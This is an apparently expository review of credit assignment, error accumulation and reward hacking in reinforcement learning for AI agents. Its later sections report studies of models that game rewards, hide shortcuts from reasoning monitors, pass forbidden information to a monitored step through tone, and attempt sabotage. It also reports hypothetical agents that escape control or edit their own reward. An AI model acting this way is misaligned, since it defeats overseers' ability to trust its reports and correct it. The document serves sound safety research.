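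A good outcome may also be due to luck, and Zhang points out that the outcome alone does not show how much the action contributed. A web search that finds nothing may still have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Most current methods do not distinguish a poor decision from a lack of information.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The **Shapley value**, from cooperative game theory, gives each participant the average amount it adds to the result over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose the probability of success is 0.9 if a model reproduces a bug and repairs its cause, 0.3 if it only repairs the cause, and 0 if it only reproduces the bug. Reproducing adds 0 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its share is 0.3. Repairing adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.9 if it joins second, so its share is 0.6. The shares add up to 0.9, and a step that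 never makes a difference gets nothing.

An exact calculation needs a result for every combination of steps. Two steps have four combinations, but 64 steps have about 18 billion billion, so practical methods use a sample of them. Leaving out a step is also hard to define for an agent, since its later steps may have depended on what it learned from that one.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score for a whole response among its words or phrases. Earlier methods scored partial responses directly, but a reward model trained only on complete responses can score partial ones inaccurately. Nikulkov's results for half-finished responses show the same weakness. Shapley values do not fully avoid the problem, because the reward model may still have to score versions of the response with parts missing.

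Shapley-style credit is more natural when separate agents work together. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines the team's score with a Shapley-style share for each agent and a reward for its use of tools. It reports average gains of 23.7% over single-agent methods and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods.

### Process rewards as credit

Zhang argues that process reward models assign credit, because they replace one final score with a score for each step. But training that adds up the step scores can reward padding. Suppose a solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the last contains an error. Adding three trivial steps scored 0.9 each raises the total from 2.0 to 4.7 without fixing the error. The PURE method uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum, so the padding gains nothing.

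For mathematics, developers can estimate a step's value by running the model several times from that step, as VinePPO does during training. For agents, this means restarting a browser or software environment each time, which can take seconds to minutes. AgentPRM instead trains a step-level critic with temporal-difference learning, and reports that this needed an eighth as much data as labelling steps with repeated runs. However, bootstrapping biases the critic's estimates.

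*GRPO-VPS* (2026) assigns credit using changes in the model's own beliefs as it reasons, without a separate process reward model. On mathematics problems, models trained this way were more accurate than models trained with a process reward model from the company Skywork, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and their reasoning was shorter. These were single-turn problems with answers that a program could check.

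An agent's step often can't be judged correct or incorrect at the time the agent takes it. For example, the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. Zhang audited 42 credit assignment papers in full and found that 32 proposed methods that explicitly deal with steps whose correctness can't be checked locally. Deciding which papers belonged in this category took some judgment, and the two people who classified them disagreed on six.

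Many methods therefore rely on another model's assessment of each step, sometimes a written critique. Chen and colleagues warn that the step scores used in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. Both sets of scores could then rise while the agent's actual results stayed the same.

### Results on short and longer tasks

Most comparisons of these methods use ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba:

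| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 82.6% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

HCAPO improved on GRPO by 13.8 points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop, but it was barely ahead of GiGPO. The GACA paper quotes a higher WebShop figure for GiGPO, 75.2%, which would put GiGPO ahead of HCAPO on that benchmark.

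The table supports the claim that finer credit helps on these tasks more strongly than it supports any ranking of the newer methods. The last three rows come from papers that copied their GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier work instead of training those systems again. Training length can also affect the ranking. The smaller GACA model scored 92.2% on ALFWorld after 150 updates and 96.9% after 275. Comparisons in this field often have such gaps. In Zhang's audit, only 19 of the 42 papers fully matched the model, data and computing budget in their comparisons, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

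These tasks are also short. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and WebShop usually allows 15. Agents trained with GRPO averaged about eight steps in WebShop. According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested longer runs in *Self-Credit*, a study from Meta. Their agent answers difficult questions by searching a large collection of documents. When its context fills up, it writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it considers important. Training gives cited turns extra credit if they appear only in successful attempts and a larger penalty if they appear only in failed ones. Without this comparison between attempts, a model could collect extra credit by citing every turn.

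On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of this kind of search, the trained agents averaged nearly 40 turns. Qwen3 8B scored 40.6% when trained with the new method, 27.7% with GRPO and 26.1% with GiGPO. A method that used summaries but gave every turn equal credit reached 32.1%, so part of the lead over GRPO came from the summaries. Without the comparison between attempts, the new method's score fell to 28.9%. The test had just 83 questions, so small differences mean little.

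In this study, GiGPO beat GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32-billion-parameter model, by 38.2% to 33.3%. But with a smaller Gemma model on GAIA, a set of research questions, it scored 13.3%, below both GRPO (34.3%) and the same model without this training (23.4%). Success on ALFWorld and WebShop is therefore a poor guide to how a credit method will perform on longer research tasks.

### When an action's effect can be identified

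A training signal that raises success rates is useful, but it may not credit the actions that caused the success. Whether it does is a causal question, and Zhang sets out when that question has an answer.

One way to measure an action's effect is to restore the exact situation before it and run both the action and an alternative from there. The average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of this effect, compared with that alternative, if both branches then use the same policy, time limit, scoring rule and sources of randomness.

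The second result concerns logs. In the earlier example, the agent reproduced the bug only when the project was installed correctly, a fact missing from the log. Call that fact Z, and suppose that it is true half of the time and that every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| Z | Action taken | Observed result | Result of the other action, world 1 | Result of the other action, world 2 |
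|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reproduces the bug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False | Guesses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, reproducing the bug would always succeed and guessing would succeed half of the time, so the effect of reproducing it is +½. In world 2, the two success rates are swapped, so the effect is −½. The log cannot distinguish the two worlds, however many attempts it contains, so a method that uses only the log cannot determine whether reproducing the bug helps or hurts.

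Recording Z would not solve the problem here, because the agent always takes the same action for a given value of Z. Logs allow a valid comparison of two actions only if they include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, and if both actions sometimes occur in the same situation.

Of the methods above, the repeated continuations used by Du and colleagues come closest to the experiment, provided the environment returns to the same state. GiGPO compares logged steps that look alike, so a hidden difference between the steps can make the comparison misleading. HCAPO's scores are a language model's estimates, made in hindsight, of what was likely, and a process reward model's scores are predictions. Both kinds of score could still improve training, but they don't measure an action's effect directly.

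Even re-entering the same text may not restore a language model's exact internal state, which adds noise to the comparison. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure that noise. If restoring every state is impractical, developers could restore a small sample and check whether the credit assigned by a method that needs less compute agrees with the measured effects.

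## Why do small errors grow as the horizon lengthens?

Most of the methods described so far depend on a learned reward, a learned value estimate or both. An error of 0.01 in a single score rarely matters, but a return adds up the scores from every step, and the errors add up with them. How fast the total error grows depends largely on whether the individual errors tend to cancel out.

### From reward errors to value errors

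Suppose a learned reward differs from the true reward by at most ε at every step. The error in the first reward adds at most ε to the error in a policy's value, the next adds at most γε, and so on:

value error ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

If each learned reward is off by up to ε = 0.01, the value error can reach 1 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, it can reach ε times the number of steps. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an example of the worst case, in which a state leads back to itself forever and the true reward is 1 at each step, but the learned reward is always 1 − ε.

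If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value also rises from 100 to 1,000, so the error stays at 1% of the range. But the difference in value between two choices may not grow. In the key task, the key is worth 1 whether 98 apples or 998 lie between it and the door.

The possible loss doubles when developers use the learned reward to choose a policy. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. Let V be a policy's true value and V̂ its value under the learned reward. The loss from using π̂ is then

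V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are value errors, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

In the key task, suppose the learned reward scores each apple 0.01 too low if the agent has the key and 0.01 too high if it doesn't. Over 98 apples, the learned return with the key falls from 50 to 49.02, and the return without it rises from 49 to 49.98. Training on this reward teaches the agent to leave the key behind, although no single score is off by more than 0.01.

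The bound uses the largest error in any state, while developers usually measure a reward model's average error on a test set. If a model is accurate to 0.01 almost everywhere but wrong by 1 in a single state that the agent can keep returning to, ε is 1. At γ = 0.99, the bound is then 100, which is the whole range of possible values.

Some agents also learn a model of how their actions change the environment, and the value error caused by mistakes in that model can grow faster. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard bound on this error rises with the square of 1/(1 − γ). If the model assigns 0.5% of the probability to the wrong next states at every step, this bound is about 5,000 at γ = 0.999, although no value can exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr derive the exact worst case, which is 833 here and 33 at γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100.

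### Independent errors and shared bias

These bounds assume that every error points the same way. If the errors are instead independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of ε, many of them cancel out. Their variances add up, so the total over N steps has a standard deviation of ε√N. A shared bias of ε adds up to εN. With ε = 0.01 and no discounting, the totals are:

| Steps | Independent errors (standard deviation) | Shared bias |
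|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Real errors usually have both an independent part and a shared part, and over a long horizon even a small shared part dominates. Suppose a reward model has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a shared bias of 0.001. Its root-mean-square error on single steps is 0.01005, almost the same as without the bias. Over 10,000 steps, however, the bias adds 10 to the estimated return, while the independent errors typically change it by only about 1. Developers could detect the bias by averaging the signed errors over a few hundred steps, but only if they knew the true rewards.

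A learned reward is likely to have a bias that is shared across steps, because one network scores them all. For example, if its reviewers preferred confident wording, the model may add a small bonus whenever the agent sounds confident. This would not change which policy ranks highest if every policy received the same total bonus. But if the agent can decide when to stop, a bonus of 0.01 per step adds 100 to the total reward of an agent that continues for 10,000 steps, and only 1 to that of an agent that finishes in 100.

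### How value learning adds its own errors

Value estimates can drift even when the reward is exact. A bootstrapped critic never fits its targets perfectly, so each estimate has its own fitting error plus the error it takes over from the next state:

error(sₜ) = fitting error at sₜ + γ × error(sₜ₊₁)

Working backward from the end gives the same sum as before. Fitting errors of up to ε can produce a value error of ε/(1 − γ), even though the Bellman error never exceeds ε.

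Many methods also take a maximum at each step. Q-learning, for example, assumes that the agent will choose the best action next, so it trains towards

rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

If the estimates contain noise, the highest one is often high partly by luck. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 0.015 on average. This **maximisation bias** occurs at every step, so over 1,000 undiscounted steps it adds up to about 15. Following one fixed action instead would give a typical error of only 0.3, because independent errors partly cancel.

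The bias is largest when many actions are about equally good, and it almost disappears when one is clearly better than the rest. An agent that can try an overrated action will usually discover the mistake, but in **offline reinforcement learning** the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try it. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL* that the maximum may select an action that never appears in the data, so the critic has no data to correct its estimate.

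### A test with a billion recorded steps

More data reduces many kinds of error, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it would also solve long tasks in offline learning. The researchers generated up to a billion transitions (single recorded steps) for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task a robot arm moves eight cubes, in two it solves puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, and in the last a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The researchers made the tasks easier in other ways, such as by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images.

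None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. They generally improved with more data when the task had only two cubes or 16 buttons, so the way the researchers collected the data probably did not cause the failures.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a simple "combination lock", a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and there is no discounting, so the true value of the correct action is minus the number of steps left.

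They trained two versions of DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The 1-step version bootstraps from the next state, while the 64-step version adds up 64 observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₆₃ + maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₆₄, a)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the goal passes through about 4,000 estimates in the 1-step version and 64 in the other version. The correct values are the same for both versions, and each trained on the kind of data that suited it best.

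The researchers measured the TD error and the value error of the Q estimates, which they call the **Q error**, as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the 1-step version had much larger Q errors, and its success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Its Q errors were also larger in states farther from the goal, as expected if errors accumulate backward from the goal. Both versions used double Q-learning, which reduces maximisation bias by choosing an action with one network and scoring it with another, so that bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

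Larger networks and slower learning barely improved the 1-step version. On the robot tasks, enlarging one standard method's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, improved some results, but the agent still could not handle eight cubes. Transformers, extra critics, larger batches and five times more training did not solve the problem either, although some of these changes helped in the maze.

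Shortening the horizon helped more. The table shows success rates with 100 million transitions. The standard method, SAC+BC, trains its critic one step at a time and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The second version differs only in training its critic 25 or 50 steps at a time. SHARSA, the paper's own method, also splits the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that chooses the actions to reach it.

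| Task | SAC+BC, 1 step | SAC+BC, 25 or 50 steps | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 14% | 21% | 64% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 53% |

With a billion transitions, the results for the 20-button puzzle were almost unchanged, at 16%, 71% and 96%. SHARSA's success rate with eight cubes fell to 21%.

The gains in the second column support the explanation that value errors accumulate, because only the critic's training target changed. The cube results suggest a separate problem, since a longer step for the critic did not help there, but a two-part policy that imitated the data without any value estimates succeeded 26% of the time. Park and colleagues argue that choosing the right action for a distant goal is hard to learn even from perfect values, and that dividing the policy makes it easier. They acknowledge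 that their methods only reduce the accumulation of errors.

These experiments tested bootstrapped critics on recorded robot data. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this source of error, but it still depends on the reward being right.

### What discounting costs

The simplest way to limit the total error is to lower the discount factor. Moving from γ = 0.999 to γ = 0.99 cuts the worst-case value error by a factor of ten. But at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight, compared with 37% at γ = 0.999. An agent trained with the lower factor would accept losing 1,000 points 1,000 steps from now to gain 0.05 points immediately.

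To give a reward 10,000 steps away half its weight, developers would need a discount factor of about 0.99993. A reward error of 0.01 per step could then add up to a value error of about 144. Lowering the discount factor would reduce this error, but it would also make the estimate less sensitive to distant results.

### Shorter chains of estimates

Looking several steps ahead, as the 64-step version of DQN does, helps value estimates account for distant rewards. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) describes three drawbacks. Looking n steps ahead makes the chain of estimates n times shorter, but the chain still grows in proportion to the length of the task. A larger n also adds noise, as a higher λ does. And the method assumes that the recorded agent behaved well during those n steps. If it spent 20 of 50 steps wandering, the target still counts those 20 steps as part of the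 route.

*Transitive RL* instead builds long estimates out of halves, for tasks where the agent has to reach a given goal g from a state s as quickly as possible. The value is γ raised to the number of steps needed. If w is a point along the way, then

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

with equality if w lies on a shortest route. Joining two halves at a time can cover 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. Trying every possible midpoint and keeping the best would bring back maximisation bias, so the method considers only midpoints that appear on the same recorded route, and uses a softer form of maximum.

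*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents a method that always splits a recorded route in the middle and trains on short segments before the longer ones that depend on them. A second training objective joins pieces of different routes to find shortcuts. On the five hardest long tasks in a standard set, the method averaged 64, compared with 55 for the best earlier result.

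Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, because each estimate includes the errors in both its halves. If every join made the estimated distance one step too long, the total error over 4,096 steps would be 4,095 steps, the same as with one-step learning. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. In Jeon and Lee's controlled test, the errors grew much more slowly.

Joining segments also gives wrong values when outcomes are partly random. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The goal is one step from the first place and ten steps from the second. At γ = 0.99, the true value before teleporting is 0.938, but joining recorded segments gives 0.980, as if the agent could choose the better destination. More data does not help, because the rule converges to the wrong value. To correct this,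 they add one-step TD targets, which average over both destinations, and keep joining segments for the long stretches.

### When short segments hide the answer

Some methods go beyond shortening the chain of estimates and train only on short pieces of each record. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can make a good policy impossible to tell from a bad one, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

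In the first example, the agent chooses left or right and then passes through a long corridor. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The training segments begin after the choice and stop before the reward, so they are identical for both choices. A learner that sees only these segments has no basis for preferring left. In a similar example, the two corridors differ, but the network's internal representation of the states makes them look alike.

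The remaining example shows that a learner can also tell two policies apart and still prefer the wrong one. At each of several steps, the agent can take a reward of 1 or decline it. If it ever takes one, it receives a large penalty at the end. With ten such steps and a penalty of 1,000, taking every reward earns 10 before the penalty but −990 overall, while declining every time earns 0. Training on a return that is truncated before the penalty therefore favours taking every reward, which is the worse policy.

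These proofs are consistent with the gains that Park and colleagues found for their methods. Those methods put a value estimate at the end of each segment, which can carry information about the penalty back to earlier steps if the state shows whether the agent took a reward. The proofs apply to learners that discard everything outside the segment, and they do not show how often real tasks have the structure used in the proofs.

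Nidadala and Guthi conclude that short segments are safe only under strong conditions, such as when the best policy over a segment is also the best over the full task. Developers cannot confirm this from the segments alone, because in the paper's examples the evidence lies outside them. They also need at least some records that run to the final outcome.

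## When does an error in a learned reward or value change what the agent does?

An error of 0.01 can completely change what an agent does or have no lasting effect, depending on how training uses the number. An error in a reward changes the goal. An error in a baseline, which training subtracts from the return, only adds noise. An error in a forecast used in place of results the agent has not yet seen can make a bad action look good until real results correct it.

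### Errors in the reward

An agent might receive a reward of 1 for finishing a task, which ends the run. Its reward model also mistakenly gives 0.01 for every padding step, such as rewording a comment in the code. Without discounting, 150 padding steps earn 1.5, so an agent that pads and never finishes scores higher than one that finishes immediately. If a run is limited to 150 steps, the highest-scoring policy is to pad for 149 steps and finish on the last, for a total of 2.49.

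The discount factor determines how serious the mistake is. Finishing immediately is always worth 1, while padding without ever finishing is worth:

| Discount factor | 150 padding steps | Padding forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.39 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | Unlimited |

The agent gains by padding before it finishes if the discount factor γ is above 0.99, but does best to finish immediately if γ is below that. Developers who raise γ so that distant results count can therefore make exploiting a previously harmless error the agent's main goal.

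As with the hidden tests that tried only one input, a more accurate critic would not help.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, however badly developers choose them. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for **potential-based shaping**. Developers give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each reward:

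extra rewardₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a run of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the run ends, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

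In the padding example without discounting, suppose each padding step raises the potential by 0.01. The agent still collects 1.5 over 150 steps, but loses it all when the run ends and the potential drops back to zero. The faulty reward model makes no such deduction. The deduction has to happen however the run ends. If the training program stops a run at the time limit and skips the deduction, padding again increases the agent's total reward.

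Schulman and colleagues considered adding the change in a value function V to each reward, which is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. A process reward model scores each step for correctness, and these scores usually do not have this form, so adding them up can reward an agent for padding its answer with extra steps.

### Errors in a baseline

Policy training often subtracts a baseline b(s), usually the critic's estimate, from the return. The update for an action is then (G − b(s)) ∇log π(a | s). Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the baseline's contribution is zero:

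Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof holds even if b(s) is inaccurate, as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

In the bug example, the agent is equally likely to reproduce the bug or guess. It succeeds 70% of the time after reproducing the bug and 30% of the time after guessing. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of reproducing the bug, the average update to that parameter is 0.1 for any baseline. With the correct baseline of 0.5, the variance of the update is 0.0525. If the critic wrongly estimates the starting state's value as 0.9, the variance is 0.0925, and the agent needs about 1.8 times as many attempts to estimate the average update equally precisely.

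Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that value estimates are a safer way to assign credit than process rewards, because a wrong baseline gives the agent no new goal to exploit. Noise from a wrong baseline can still be a problem. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate one fixed language model's chance of success on mathematics problems. The larger critics were barely more accurate than the small ones, and results at every size varied sharply with the random starting point.

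### Errors in a forecast of the next state

A critic's estimates often serve as more than a baseline. The one-step advantage estimate contains two of them:

Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

An error in V(s), the value of the current state, cancels on average, but an error in V(s′), the value of the next state, does not, because the next state depends on the action.

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.95 to the state after the agent hides the symptom, when the true value is 0.1, and correctly assigns 0.9 to the state after a real repair. One-step training then makes hiding the symptom more likely. Training on full returns (λ = 1) uses the critic only as a baseline, so the agent would still learn from actual outcomes, in which hiding the symptom succeeds 10% of the time. Values of λ between 0 and 1 keep part of the bias. Shan and colleagues' argument therefore holds in full only at λ = 1.

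The agent's own experience can correct a wrong value estimate, but not a wrong reward. As the agent hides more symptoms and fails the hidden tests, the critic learns to assign low value to the resulting states. This correction can't happen in offline learning, because the agent has to try the action and survive the result.

### Overoptimisation

Errors in a reward do more damage as training searches harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this with an intended reward R, a proxy R̂ used in training, and a budget that limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. When the budget grows, the best available proxy score cannot fall, because every policy that was available before still is, but the policy with that score may earn less of the intended reward.

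A policy can score well because its work is good or because the proxy reward for that work is too high. Early in training, most gains in score come from better work. Once the easy improvements run out, exploiting errors in the proxy becomes the easier way to score higher. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts behaviour as **reward hacking** when it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

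Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the resulting curve in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the large model's score:

choosing the best of n responses: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

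Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly errors cancel it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula peaks at d = 5 and the gain falls to zero by d = 10.

As the first formula shows, overoptimisation can happen without any change to the model's weights, such as when developers search for a better prompt. *Optimizing the Score* points out that one misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, although developers can read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

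Those curves came from single responses. When a task has several steps, an agent's earlier steps can also change how its later ones score. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on tests that the researchers held back.

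In another of their tasks, the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, but the agent can score with both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published results, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Farquhar and colleagues built these tasks to make hacking possible, so the rates are poor evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

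### A penalty on the wrong text

Training can also penalize a model for reporting a bad action rather than for taking it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model scored lower if it took a shortcut and said so than if it took the same shortcut silently. Training therefore made the model less likely to admit the shortcut, whether or not it discouraged the shortcut itself.

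Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, although a developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen an improvement.

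After Google removed the visibility of the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout a comparable run. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop, but the evidence is one small run that was not part of any released model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

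OpenAI researchers had found a similar problem in coding agents in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, they made the reward depend partly on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Light optimisation produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With heavier optimisation, the agents kept reward hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Google now cites its own case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

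### When learned values fail in new situations

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even when every reward it received was correct. This is called **goal misgeneralisation**, and the standard example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a platform game. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so testing on similar levels could not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

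In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that planning makes this problem more serious. An agent that plans compares options before it can collect the true reward for any of them, so it ranks them by its learned value function. Training brings that function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ for the original plans that a capable planner comes up with.

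If the agent chooses badly, the reward will correct the value function afterwards, but for some plans that correction comes too late. Byrnes's examples are plans in which the agent copies itself out of the developers' control or edits its own reward function.

Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses a highly addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which Byrnes likens to editing their own reward function. This is a good decision from the person's point of view, but the same pattern would be a failure for a programmer who relied on the reward to control an agent.

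The argument is strongest for agents that use a critic to choose between plans, like the future brain-like system Byrnes has in mind. A language model trained with GRPO has no critic, though its policy can still misgeneralise, as the CoinRun agent's did. Byrnes also sees no simple remedy, because the agent learns to exploit the reward's mistakes if training keeps fitting the values to the reward, but stopping early may leave the values wrong in situations the agent has not met.

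Behaviour learned from a flawed reward can also carry over to new tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on examples of hacks that did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would do serious harm. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the behaviour may generalise less widely in practice.

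Studies disagree about how far misbehaviour spreads once a model learns to hack rewards. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to hack real coding tasks also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and found that they consistently learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs.

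### MONA: no credit from later rewards

In the test-writing task, ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first step credit for the reward at the second. A trivial test therefore paid off later, when the code passed it. Farquhar and colleagues remove that payoff. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (**MONA**), trains each action only on a score available at that step:

r_MONA(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

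Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a model or a written rule. The training program splits each run into single steps, adds the forecast to the reward and updates the policy as usual. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0, so the training rewards foresight only through the overseer's forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to set up later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast, for example by making a bad action look promising. Because the forecast is part of the reward, the agent will also learn to pad if the overseer wrongly expects padding to be useful, and no later result will correct the error.

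In the test-writing task, both methods used the same rewards, and the score for valid and correct tests served as the forecast. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests. In the grid task, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended in 99.9% of runs and never blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked, training with MONA still removed the behaviour.

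A third task tested whether an agent would hide forbidden information from a monitor to use in its own later decision. The agent first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers set the correct answers so that nationality always predicted them and cash flow predicted them 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

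An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit without alerting a monitor that checked the summaries for nationality. It had learned to hint at the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

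### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but this becomes harder as agents can do more in one step. An agent could also stumble on a longer hack by accident, because MONA only removes the reward for setting one up.

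The larger drawback is that the agent won't learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake. An overseer would have scored it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised in early 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could usually detect and correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts that short-sighted training reduces performance and that a very capable agent could exploit the overseer's approval, but concludes that such training leaves much less room for hacking.

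A good enough forecast by the overseer would avoid the loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer knows the true value of the next state under that policy. If the overseer instead knows the values under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Both guarantees are about performance as measured by the task's rewards, so they are only as useful as those rewards.

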